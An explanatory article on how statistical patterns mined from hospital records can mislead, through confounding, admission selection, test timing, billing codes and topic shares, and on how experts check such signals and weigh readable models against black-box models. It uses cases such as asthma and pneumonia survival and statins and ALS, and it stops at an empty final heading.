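Patients with asthma die more often than other patients who get the same care, but their overall death rate is lower, at 6.9%, because most of them get intensive care. If a hospital relied on that rate and sent them all home, 15% would die.

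A test on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients also received the usual care. Data from a second hospital would probably show the same pattern, unless that hospital treated asthma less urgently. The problem was much easier to find by reading the rule, which even people without medical training could see was odd.

*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) distinguishes between observed risk and counterfactual risk, which is the risk if everyone received a particular treatment. For patients with asthma, the observed risk is 6.9%, and the counterfactual risk if they all stayed at home is 15%. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the counterfactual risk, while an insurer estimating future costs would want the observed risk because it expects patients to get the usual care. Caruana therefore argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use.

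The team noticed the pattern because the rule was readable, but the explanation came from the doctors. The team couldn't easily check that explanation, because the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, none of them about treatment. The data also can't show how dangerous asthma would be without prompt care. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk. The researchers could fix this by changing one weight, but choosing the new weight would have required medical judgment.

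The rules were also incomplete. In the reanalysis, which used an early form of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too got faster or more aggressive treatment. The researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed either pattern. They knew several ways to correct a neural network's mistake about asthma, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other mistakes needed fixing. The early EBM had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so its readability didn't reduce accuracy on these data.

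### When a third factor influences both

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences two things and makes them appear directly related. Diabetes, for example, confounds the Strasbourg rule "metformin → hypertension" because it influences both. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* adds that a confounder must not be a step on the path between the two things. In the pneumonia example, asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so intensive care was not a confounder.

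Researchers can adjust for a confounder by comparing patients who are similar in that respect, but this works only if the records measure it well. In *Average Treatment Effect Estimation with Non-binary Instrumental Variables* (2025), overweight patients with lung cancer seemed slightly less likely to die within two years. The difference was 5 percentage points before adjustment and 4 afterwards, but both 95% intervals included zero. Earlier observational studies had also linked a higher BMI to better survival.

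The researchers then used an instrumental variable, something that affects patients' weight but should affect their survival only through weight. With it, they estimated that being overweight *raised* the risk of death by 30 percentage points, with an interval of 18 to 42. They suspect that smoking confounded the simpler comparisons, even after adjustment for smoking status or amount smoked. Other research has found that among smokers, overweight patients survive longer than patients of normal weight, but among people who have never smoked, they die sooner.

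An effect of 30 points is very large, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the instrument that are hard to verify. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat extra weight as protective.

Reading the rule "overweight → lower risk of death" would reveal little here, because it doesn't include smoking. Testing it on patients who had never smoked would be more useful, since the pattern should reverse among them. Testing it at another hospital where most patients smoke would probably just confirm it.

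### How admission creates a pattern

Hospital records leave out people who never came to hospital, which can make two unrelated conditions appear linked. Suppose two conditions each affect 10% of 100,000 people, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. A hospital admits 5% of people with neither condition, 50% of those with only one and 75% of those with both.

| | People | Admission rate | Admitted |
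|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither condition** | 81,000 | 5% | 4,050 |
| **Only the first** | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| **Only the second** | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| **Both** | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | | 13,800 |

Among admitted patients with the second condition, 750 of 5,250 (14%) also have the first. Among those without the second, 4,500 of 8,550 (53%) have the first. The second condition therefore seems to protect people from the first. This form of selection bias, often called Berkson's bias, arises because patients without the second condition usually had some other reason for admission, and the first condition is a common reason.

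The adjusted residual for the pair is about −45, so the pattern would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple testing. Using the absence of the second condition to predict the first would give an AUC of 0.69 among admitted patients, but only 0.50 in the whole population.

Reading the pattern does little to expose the fault, because doctors can often think of a reason why one disease might protect against another. Other hospitals with similar admission rules would show the same pattern, and combining their records would make it more significant. The easiest way to expose the fault is to test the pattern in people the hospital didn't select, such as everyone registered with a group of family doctors.

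This may help explain why asthma also looks protective in much larger databases. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, compared 23,386 people with asthma to 203,603 without it. All were in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for age, income, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for people with asthma. Four other datasets gave similar results.

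The researchers think that asthma may prepare the immune system to fight infection, and hope that studying this could lead to treatments for other patients. Better intensive care can't easily explain their result, because the patients with asthma were less likely to need it. But if doctors admit people with asthma when their infections are still mild, those in hospital will be less ill on average, and fewer will need intensive care or die. The researchers don't seem to have adjusted for how severe the infection was on arrival. Zein and Erzurum also note that earlier case-control studies had linked asthma to a higher risk of invasive pneumococcal infection.

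Some of the evidence is harder to explain this way. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the intensive care database MIMIC-III and adjusted for illness severity scores. Among patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment, the rate of death was 35% lower with stable asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.97), but this estimate rests on only 27 deaths among 125 patients with stable asthma. The risk seemed higher during an asthma attack, but that group had only 17 patients.

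*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports a similar link among patients with COVID-19 in Spain. Patients with asthma had 22% lower odds of death overall and 27% lower odds among hospital patients. Asthma may therefore have some real protective effect, but repeated findings in hospital patients can't show how much of the association is due to selection.

### When ordering a test predicts more than its result

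Doctors order tests based on what they suspect, so having had a test may predict a patient's future even if the result was normal.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals saw over one year. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they first examined whether having had the test, regardless of its result, predicted whether the records listed the patient as alive three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race and a Bonferroni correction, it did for 233 types (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were less likely to die.

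Agniel and colleagues then compared the test results with the timing of the tests, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same type. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped (68%). Much of this advantage came from the time between tests. When they used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the result for 51% of tests and the hour or day for 48%.

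White blood cell counts provide a good example:

| White cell count | Time of test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 4 am | 85.4% |
| **Low** | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| **High** | 4 pm | 91.4% |

Patients with normal results at 4 am did worse than patients with abnormal results at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether patients were staying in hospital explained only part of the link between the hour and survival.

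This information can improve predictions. For 60% of the tests that patients had at least twice, a model that used both results and timing did best. But better prediction does not mean that a normal white cell count is dangerous or that delaying a test until the afternoon would help a patient.

A reader can quickly spot the problem if the pattern includes "4 am". It is much harder to spot if the pattern contains only "white cell test: yes". Testing the pattern at another hospital could then help, particularly if that hospital orders white cell counts for everyone. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. But a drop in accuracy wouldn't explain what had gone wrong, so researchers would still need to find out how each hospital orders its tests.

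Results from economics suggest that black boxes may be more vulnerable to a change of setting. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes research on how people value gambles. Black boxes predicted better than economic models within one setting but worse when moved to another. The economic models had an advantage when the new setting involved different gambles. However, those models were based on general theories about risk. A mined rule about blood tests has no such theory behind it, so being readable wouldn't make it work in another hospital.

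The pneumonia data have a similar problem with missing measurements. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the records apparently used zero for any normal heart rate. They noticed this because the readable model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape. A black box could have relied on the zeros without anyone noticing, then made unreliable predictions at another hospital that recorded normal heart rates, such as 80.

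### Billing codes and missing deaths

Diagnosis codes partly reflect payment rules. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which paying clinics to screen for depression led to far more new depression-related diagnoses. If a clinic introduced this payment in the same year as a new drug, a mining program could link the drug to depression. A doctor might easily believe this pattern, since some drugs do affect mood. Testing the pattern at a clinic that used the drug but had no such payment would reveal the problem more easily than a doctor's review.

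Other faults are easier to spot by reading the pattern, if the reader knows the coding system. In the sepsis data that Huang and colleagues used, 12.7% of patients without asthma had a separate diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, but only one of the 125 patients with stable asthma did. A mining program could report that the two diseases almost never occur together. But the researchers' definition of stable asthma included a code for "chronic obstructive asthma", so some patients with both diseases may have received that single code instead of two separate ones. A medical coder could recognize this immediately, whereas a test on data from another hospital with the same coding system would find the same pattern.

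Limits on the number of diagnosis codes can also make a mild disease look protective. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (Zein, Love and Erzurum, 2017) uses a national database that records up to 25 diagnoses per stay. If coders list the most serious problems first, they may run out of room for mild asthma in the sickest patients. Asthma would then appear more often in the records of patients who were likely to survive. This could explain the low death rate among patients with asthma in that study, but nobody has shown that it does.

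Errors in recording the outcome are harder to see because the pattern can still look sensible. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared health records for patients with advanced lung cancer with a more complete source of death data. Missing deaths made median survival look about half a month longer for patients on platinum drugs. In a simulation where the records captured only 63.4% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months. If a hospital often misses deaths at home, a treatment that lets more patients go home could appear to save lives. Comparing the records with a national death register would expose this error, but studying the pattern more closely would not.

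### What ranges and shares can hide

Grouping measurements into ranges can leave confounding within a range. Suppose that the group "Age: high" has equal numbers of 70-year-olds and 85-year-olds. At 70, 20% of people take a certain drug and 10% have a certain disease. At 85, the figures are 60% and 30%. The drug and the disease are unrelated at each age, but in the combined group, 25% of people on the drug have the disease, compared with 17% of the others. Researchers who compared only people in the "high" group might wrongly think they had ruled out age as the explanation.

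The label "Age: high" doesn't show the problem, so a doctor would need to look at exact ages. Testing the pattern at another hospital might help if that hospital's oldest patients were all about the same age, because the link would then mostly disappear.

A curve can show changes in risk that are hidden when a measurement is divided into ranges. In the pneumonia data, the readable model's curve for age had small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though it could also be an error in the model. Medical experts in the original project had divided age into ten ranges, including 64–68 and 84–88. Each jump falls inside one of these ranges, so a model that used them would have hidden both. When the researchers gave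 their model the experts' ranges for all measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. But Caruana and colleagues caution against interpreting their curves as causal, since adding or removing one variable can change the curves for others.

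Converting text into topics can also create misleading patterns, because topic models usually describe a document by the share of it that belongs to each topic, and the shares must sum to one. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 words in a discharge summary are about the heart, a share of 40%. If a nurse adds 1,000 words of standard advice, the heart's share falls to 20%, although the text about the heart hasn't changed. A mining program could then link standard advice to less heart disease.

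When one topic's share of a document rises, the other topics' shares must fall on average. If the shares of k topics all vary by the same amount, the average correlation between two of them is −1 / (k − 1), or about −0.02 with 50 topics. The benchmark that tested PDD had about 52,000 discharge summaries. In a sample of that size, even a correlation this small would be more than four standard errors from zero, which is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 1,225 pairs of topics.

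Reading the pattern or testing it at another hospital does little to reveal this fault. A doctor could easily think of a medical reason why two topics rarely appear together, and the link would reappear at any hospital that also measured topics as shares. Researchers could find the fault by counting the words on each topic instead, because adding advice to a summary doesn't reduce the number of words about the heart.

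## What should experts do with a significant pattern they cannot explain?

An unexplained pattern is one that passes a statistical test but has no accepted medical or data-related explanation. Experts who discard it because it is unfamiliar can miss a discovery, while those who invent a plausible story for it can mistake a fault in the records for medical knowledge. To avoid both mistakes, they can treat the pattern as an open question, start with the easiest checks, and change patients' care only as far as is justified by the evidence and the possible harm of waiting.

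### How much should plausibility count?

In a 1965 lecture on telling causes from mere associations, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill included biological plausibility among the things to consider. He warned that researchers can't demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin that passengers carried on an emigrant ship, although body lice are now known to spread the disease.

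The opposite problem is that plausible explanations are easy to produce. Zein and Erzurum suggested that asthma might prepare the immune system to fight infection, which would explain why their patients with asthma died less often. If those patients had died more often, damaged airways would have explained it just as well. A doctor's opinion is worth more if the doctor predicts the direction of the link before seeing the result.

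Some invented numbers show how much plausibility can matter. Suppose that 10% of the links doctors find plausible are real, compared with 0.1% of those they find implausible. A test passes 80% of real links and, by chance, 0.1% of false ones. If the records are biased, it passes 10% of false ones.

| | Chance that the link is real before the test | After passing, if only chance can mislead | After passing, if the records are biased |
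|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible link** | 10% | 99% | 47% |
| **Implausible link** | 0.1% | 44% | 0.8% |

If the pattern passed a second test at a hospital without the bias, the 0.8% would rise to about 86%, but passing at a hospital with the same bias would add almost nothing. So it makes sense to investigate plausible patterns first and to require more evidence for implausible ones, but implausibility alone is a poor reason to delete a pattern.

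### Checking the records first

Suppose a mining program reports a link between drug A and finding B that no doctor can explain. An analyst can start by looking up the 60 patients who have both, which is easy with PDD because its output links patterns to patients. The 60 may turn out to be 20 people with three hospital stays each. Or nearly all may come from one clinic, in which case the clinic's habits are the first thing to investigate.

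Clinicians can then read the charts to see whether each patient really took the drug, whether the finding was real, and which came first. They also need to check patients who didn't take the drug. Suppose 15 of the 60 findings among patients on drug A are recording errors. Removing only those would make the link look weaker, but if a quarter of the 340 findings in the other patients are also errors, the finding is still about 3.4 times as common on drug A. Ideally, the clinicians judge the finding without knowing who took the drug.

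Changes in how a hospital collects data can also create patterns. *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice* (Mandreoli, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) describes Covid-19 records from a hospital in Modena, Italy, where doctors began measuring interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, only after several weeks. The team's first dataset therefore didn't include it. A program that searched the whole period could link having this test to anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new treatment. Plotting the link month by month would help expose this.

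Mandreoli and colleagues also distinguish between events that didn't happen and events that nobody recorded. A missing diagnosis could be either. They recommend keeping a searchable history of every change that software makes to the data, which would let an analyst check whether a processing step created the pattern.

If the pattern survives, the researchers should next test it on data that they didn't use to find it. Before the test, they should write down the exact drug, finding, time window and direction of the link, so that they can't adjust the pattern to fit the new data. They should then repeat the test at another institution, preferably one that differs in whatever they suspect is causing the pattern.

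Only then is it worth paying for a study of cause and effect. Researchers could compare people starting drug A with people starting another drug for the same disease, including only those who don't have finding B at the start. A randomized trial would give stronger evidence but may be unethical if the suspected effect is serious. Researchers can sometimes reanalyse trials that tested the drug for another reason.

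### Using links that should not exist

A negative control is a comparison in which researchers expect to find no effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown nails in a comparison of two blood thinners, since neither drug should cause them.

If patients on drug A also have more ingrown nails than similar patients, the drug probably isn't causing them. The patients' doctors may examine them more often, which could also explain the extra cases of finding B.

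A negative control only works if it shares the same sources of bias as the original link. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, point out that nobody can fully verify this. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the biases should be similar. A control that shows no link can also be misleading if it has too few cases, or if two biases cancel out.

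Experts can also use many negative controls to measure how far a study design tends to go wrong. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, did this for three published analyses, repeating them on substitute databases. One compared liver injury in people taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with liver injury in tuberculosis patients on other drugs. The other two examined whether the antidepressant sertraline was linked to bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, one by comparing people who bled with people who didn't (a case-control design) and the other by comparing periods on and off the drug in the same people (a self-controlled design).

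The team then ran each analysis on drugs that shouldn't cause the outcome. A drug qualified only if its official label didn't mention the outcome or anything related to it, a reference book on drug-induced diseases didn't list the drug as a cause, and the team found no study showing that it was one.

| | Isoniazid | Sertraline, case-control | Sertraline, self-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratio for the drug (1 = no link)** | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
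| **Typical ratio for the control drugs** | 0.95 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| **Control drugs with p below 0.05** | 17 of 34 | 33 of 46 | 33 of 46 |
| **The same after calibration** | 2 of 34 | 5 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| **Calibrated p-value for the drug** | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

About 5% of the control drugs should have had significant results by chance, but 50% to 72% did. All three original results had p-values below 0.001. Yet sertraline's ratio of 2.2 was slightly lower than the typical ratio for drugs thought not to cause bleeding.

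Empirical calibration replaces the usual assumption that a harmless drug has a ratio of 1 with the spread of ratios in the control drugs. It works with logarithms:

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Here y is the log of the drug's ratio, and s is its standard error, which measures random variation. The mean and spread of the bias, μ and σ, come from the control drugs. For isoniazid:

(1.39 + 0.05) / √(0.54² + 0.20²) ≈ 2.5

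Without calibration, z would be nearly 7. The calibrated value is still beyond 1.96, so isoniazid stands out from the control drugs.

More patients would make s smaller but wouldn't change σ. With the bias in the isoniazid analysis, a ratio would have to exceed about 2.7 to be significant, even in an unlimited database. The result for Drug D, the invented drug that raised the rate of finding B from 4.0% to 4.1% in 100 million patients, could not be significant.

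Drug A has an odds ratio of about 3.7. Its calibrated p-value would be about 0.02 if the control drugs at its hospital gave results like those in the isoniazid analysis, but about 0.3 if they gave results like those in the case-control analysis. The pattern's original residual of 9.4 can't show which applies, so the hospital has to run its own controls.

Failing this test doesn't show that a drug is safe. Sertraline's label warns of an increased risk of bleeding, but neither analysis could separate such an effect from the bias. Schuemie and colleagues expect calibration to greatly increase the number of real effects that researchers miss, and would prefer less biased study designs.

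The method also assumes that the bias follows a bell curve whose mean and spread researchers can estimate correctly. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) calls this the key assumption. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls don't represent the bias in the original link. Six of the bleeding controls were questionable in this respect because they are drugs for ulcers or anaemia, which patients may take as a result of bleeding. But removing them lowered the typical ratio only from about 2.5 to 2.1, so sertraline still wouldn't have stood out.

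### How drug regulators handle a signal

Drug regulators already have a system for handling unexplained patterns. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that justifies further investigation. A signal may come from a statistical search of side-effect reports, a published study or a single striking case.

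After detecting a signal, reviewers validate it by checking that the evidence is good enough to justify more work. A designated regulator then confirms that it needs a full European assessment. The agency's safety committee sets priorities, examines the evidence and recommends what to do. The high statistical score that started the process doesn't determine the outcome. The committee may ask the manufacturer for more data, change the product information, restrict the medicine's use, or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

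The sheer number of reports makes the filtering necessary. KFF Health News' *Researchers Use Data Mining To Find Possible Rare Side Effects* describes a World Health Organization centre that received about 200,000 reports a year and identified about 60 serious signals. According to the article, false alarms can divert regulators' time and money from more urgent dangers.

Side-effect reports are weaker evidence than health records in that they don't show how many people took a drug without any problem. Programs therefore have to use scores much like lift, calculated from the reports alone. News coverage or a doctor's suspicion can raise these scores even when the true risk hasn't changed.

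### Paroxetine, pravastatin and blood sugar

Tatonetti and colleagues (2011) searched reports to the US Food and Drug Administration for drug pairs whose side effects resembled those of drugs that disturb blood sugar. The antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin stood out as a pair, although neither did alone.

The team then checked health records from three hospital systems. Patients' blood glucose rose by an average of 19 mg/dl after they started taking both drugs, and by 48 mg/dl in those with diabetes. Other pairs of similar drugs didn't have this effect. Glucose also rose in insulin-resistant mice that received both drugs. The investigation was unusually thorough because the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Later experiments suggested a mechanism. Paroxetine reduced insulin secretion in cells, and diabetic rats seemed to have greater exposure to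 paroxetine when they also received pravastatin.

The finding had less support in larger or separate groups of patients. In the records of a primary care organization in Palo Alto, California, glucose did not differ significantly between 65 patients taking this pair of drugs and 2,084 taking 19 similar pairs. But 65 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the analysis compared different people rather than the same people before and after they started the drugs.

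*Incidence of type 2 diabetes among patients* (Gooden, Bibeau and colleagues, 2015) used two insurance databases with more than 700,000 new users of paroxetine or pravastatin. The relative risk of new type 2 diabetes for people taking both drugs, compared with pravastatin alone, was 1.05 in one database (95% interval 0.76 to 1.44) and 0.94 in the other (0.90 to 0.97). The second result seems more likely to reflect a small remaining bias than a slight protective effect of adding paroxetine, and a bias of that size could also hide a small harm.

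According to its description, GSK's *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine* excluded anyone with recorded diabetes or impaired glucose tolerance, so it left out the patients in whom Tatonetti and colleagues had found the largest rise in glucose. Follow-up was short, and glucose can rise without leading to a diabetes diagnosis. GSK has sold paroxetine, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

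The drug pair probably doesn't cause many new cases of diabetes in the short term, but it is still uncertain whether it raises glucose in people who already have diabetes. *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022) continues to list higher glucose as a possible concern. Pharmacy Times' *Mixing 2 common drugs may be deadly for diabetics* greatly overstated the evidence, which was about blood glucose, not deaths.

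### Statins and ALS

A search of the FDA's reports also linked statins, the class of cholesterol drugs that includes pravastatin, to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Colman and colleagues (2008), in *An evaluation of a data mining signal for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, checked this link using data from long-term trials that compared statins with a placebo. Those trials assigned treatment at random, so the researchers didn't have to guess which differences between patients might explain the link.

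According to HealthDay's *Statins Don't Raise Risk of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, the analysis pooled 41 trials with about 64,000 patients on statins and 56,000 on placebo. Nine patients on statins and ten on placebo developed ALS. These results do not support the signal, but with only 19 cases, they are compatible with anything from about a third of the placebo risk to nearly double it. The FDA therefore kept investigating. It expected results from another study within six to nine months, according to its notice, which the Saudi regulator (SFDA) reposted as *Statin drugs and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)* (2008).

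Two studies of side-effect reports had found the link between statins and ALS. *Statins and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2009) points out that their databases overlapped, so one was not a fully independent replication of the other. It adds that statin use in older age groups rose from about 5% in 1991 to 40% in 1998 without a similar increase in ALS. If statins quickly doubled the risk, cases should have risen by about a third (1.40 / 1.05 = 1.33). The paper concludes that researchers should discount the original signals of a strong association.

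Muscle damage is a known side effect of statins, so doctors may have been quicker to report muscle weakness from ALS when a patient took one. That could explain the signal, but it is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, for example by checking whether reports of other muscle diseases show the same excess.

A small effect is harder to exclude. *Mendelian Randomization Analysis Reveals Statins Potentially Increase Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Risk* used inherited gene variants as instrumental variables and linked a genetic tendency to take statins to 8.5% higher odds of ALS (95% interval 2.5% to 14.8%). Variants that affect cholesterol through the enzyme statins block had no clear link to ALS, which makes it less certain that the drugs are responsible. *Lipid Metabolism and Statin Therapy in Neurodegenerative Diseases* calls the overall evidence inconsistent. A 2021 meta-analysis found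 no link, and a 2017 study linked statins to a lower risk.

### A psychiatry topic and infectious disease

The 2025 PDD benchmark contains a pattern that still needs this kind of checking. Zhou and colleagues found that discharge summaries with codes for hepatitis C, septicaemia and a bowel infection had low values for the topic GPT-4 had named after psychiatry and suicidal behaviour, but they don't explain why. Doctors might expect the opposite for hepatitis C, because it often spreads through shared needles and many people who inject drugs also have psychiatric illnesses.

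The pattern describes words in documents, which isn't enough to conclude that hospitals neglect the mental health of patients with infections, or to dismiss the pattern as nonsense. With 50 topics, the average topic accounts for 2% of a summary, or about 30 words out of 1,500. If PDD split the values into equal-sized groups, as the 2023 version did, "low" would mean only that a summary was in the bottom third for this dataset. The difference from the middle third could be a sentence or two.

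The topic's name is the easiest thing to check. Researchers could read the topic's most common words and the summaries with the highest values for it, without seeing the name GPT-4 gave it. If many of those summaries don't mention psychiatric care, the name is wrong and the pattern is no longer puzzling.

The infectious group was also low on three other topics, which GPT-4 had named after low blood pressure on standing, examination of the cranial nerves, and strokes and aneurysms. These topics act as rough negative controls, since it's hard to see why one medical mechanism would reduce all four. A long account of an infection and its antibiotics could reduce them all by leaving them a smaller share of the text, which researchers could check by counting words.

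Differences between the hospital's departments could also explain the pattern. Neurologists write about cranial nerves and strokes, and stroke patients often have high blood pressure and high blood fats, two of the diagnoses in the contrasting group. If so, the pattern should weaken when researchers compare patients from the same department.

If the pattern remained after these checks, clinicians who don't know the topic values could read a random sample of summaries from both groups and record whether each patient saw a psychiatrist. The researchers could then look for the same difference in psychiatric diagnoses and drug orders, which don't depend on the topic model. They could do this first in patients outside the benchmark and then at another hospital. Until then, the pattern is worth recording and checking, but it isn't a reason to change anyone's psychiatric care.

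### When to act without an explanation

Experts can act on a pattern without knowing its mechanism, but stronger actions need stronger evidence. A reasonable scale would be:

| Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|
| **The pattern passes a corrected test in one dataset** | Record it, along with how the search was done |
| **Charts and data checks reveal no obvious fault** | Investigate it in new data |
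| **It recurs in untouched data and at a different kind of hospital** | Monitor patients for it |
| **It also stands out from negative controls, or a well-designed causal study supports it** | Warn doctors and patients, and say what is uncertain |
| **A trial, or several causal studies with different weaknesses, support it** | Change treatment |

Waiting for the next level can be a mistake when the possible harm is serious and a precaution has few drawbacks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that drug A causes liver failure, and that if it does, it causes five extra cases per 10,000 patients. Switching 10,000 patients to another drug would prevent one case on average (20% × 5). That is worth doing if the other drug is equally safe, effective and affordable. If drug A also prevents 50 heart attacks that the other drug wouldn't, switching would do far more harm than good.

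The same reasoning supports different responses to the two real signals. Asking people with diabetes to watch their glucose closely after starting paroxetine with pravastatin is reasonable even though the evidence is mixed, because many already measure it and watching it closely takes little extra effort. For the ALS signal, continuing statins while the FDA looked for better evidence was the safer choice. Stopping them could have caused heart attacks and strokes in many people to avoid a rare disease that the drugs might not cause.

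Even if each warning is a small burden, doctors would soon ignore them if a hospital displayed one for every mined pattern. Anyone who introduces an early warning should therefore decide at the start when to review it and what result would lead them to remove it.

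## When does reading a model repay the accuracy it costs?

For a hospital, a readable model is worth choosing over a more accurate black box only if reading it prevents enough mistakes to make up for the ill patients it misses. In experiments, seeing how a model works has rarely helped people catch its mistakes while using it. Reading seems more useful when developers and doctors check a model before anyone relies on it, or when researchers are looking for new hypotheses.

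### The value of finding five more patients

Net benefit measures how much good a model does if a hospital acts on its predictions. It counts the ill patients the model finds and subtracts the false alarms, after weighting them by how harmful they are compared with missing an ill patient:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives and n is the number of patients. The treatment threshold, t, is the lowest risk at which the hospital would treat someone. At a threshold of 10%, the hospital accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

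In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill:

| | Ill patients found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black box** | 80 | 90 | 0.070 |
| **Readable model** | 75 | 90 | 0.065 |
| **Treat everyone** | 100 | 900 | 0 |

For the black box, the calculation is:

80 / 1,000 − (90 / 1,000) × (1 / 9) = 0.070

The black-box model provides the same benefit as finding 70 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The readable model provides 93% of that benefit. To make up the difference, reading the model must lead to five more true positives or 45 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients.

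That is difficult if doctors do the reading one patient at a time. The 25 ill patients the readable model misses are among the 835 it doesn't flag, and checking all 835 at two minutes each would take about 28 hours. Doctors are more likely to read the 165 alerts and dismiss the ones that look wrong. They would have to dismiss half of the false alarms without dismissing any true ones. For each ill patient they dismissed by mistake, they would need to dismiss nine more false alarms.

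Correcting the model itself is much more efficient, because someone does it once and the correction applies to every later patient.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The figure of 45 false alarms depends on the threshold. For a deadly disease with a safe, cheap treatment, a hospital might choose a threshold of 5%, so that missing one patient counts as much as 19 false alarms. With the same counts, even removing all 90 false alarms wouldn't make up for five missed patients. With a threshold of 50%, removing five false alarms would be enough. In practice, changing the threshold would also change which patients the models flag.

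The gap between the models could also be due to chance. Suppose both models find the same 65 ill patients, the black box alone finds another 15, and the readable model alone finds another 10. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 15 patients, so a test on 1,000 patients couldn't show which model was better. In the heart survey described earlier, the gap was close to zero, so even a very small benefit from reading the model would have made up for the lost accuracy.

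Two models rarely raise the same number of false alarms. In the hospital readmission study, XGBoost found 42 more returning patients than logistic regression but raised roughly 110 more false alarms. This is an improvement only if finding one more returning patient outweighs about 2.6 false alarms, which corresponds to a risk threshold below about 28%.

The formula also assumes that doctors act on every alert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that people seldom examine the assumption that a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician. If doctors ignored a fifth of the black box's alerts because it gave no reasons, its net benefit would fall to 0.056, below the readable model's. So a readable model could be the better choice because doctors were more willing to follow it.

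### If the black box might fail at a new hospital

Suppose another hospital wants to use one of the two models. The black box might find only 65 of the 100 ill patients there, which would lower its net benefit to 0.055, while the readable model holds steady at 0.065. If p is the probability of this failure, the expected net benefit of the black box is:

0.070 − 0.015p

This is below 0.065 when p is more than one third. It's hard to know whether p is that high. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* names differences between training and deployment as one reason AI can fail, but that doesn't give a probability. The black box might also produce more false alarms when it fails. If they doubled to 180, the readable model would be better whenever the chance of failure was above 20%.

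The most doubtful assumption is that the readable model will perform as well in the new setting. It learns from the same records as the black box and can pick up the same local habits. If the readable model found 70 patients in the new setting instead of 75, the black box's chance of failure would have to exceed one half for the readable model to be the better choice. If the readable model found only 60, the black box would always be better.

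A readable model has a real advantage if someone can find its faults and correct them. Suppose that both models start with the same serious fault. The readable model is then better if:

p × q × h > 0.005

Here p is the probability of such a fault, q is the probability that readers find and correct it, and h is the net benefit lost if they don't. If h is 0.015 and readers always find the fault, p again has to exceed one third. If they find it only half the time, p has to exceed two thirds. But if the fault would cause the models to miss 50 more ill patients, h is 0.05, and reading is worthwhile when p is above 20%, even if readers find the fault only half the time.

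The hospital can test both models on its own past patients, so it may not have to guess whether the black box will fail. With 100 ill patients, the measured share that a model finds has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 80% from 65%. The hospital could then use the black box if it works and the readable model if it doesn't. That is better on average than choosing either in advance, as long as the test takes little time and money. But the test wouldn't reveal a fault that affects both hospitals' records, such as the misleading link between asthma and survival from pneumonia.

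### Do people who can read a model catch its mistakes?

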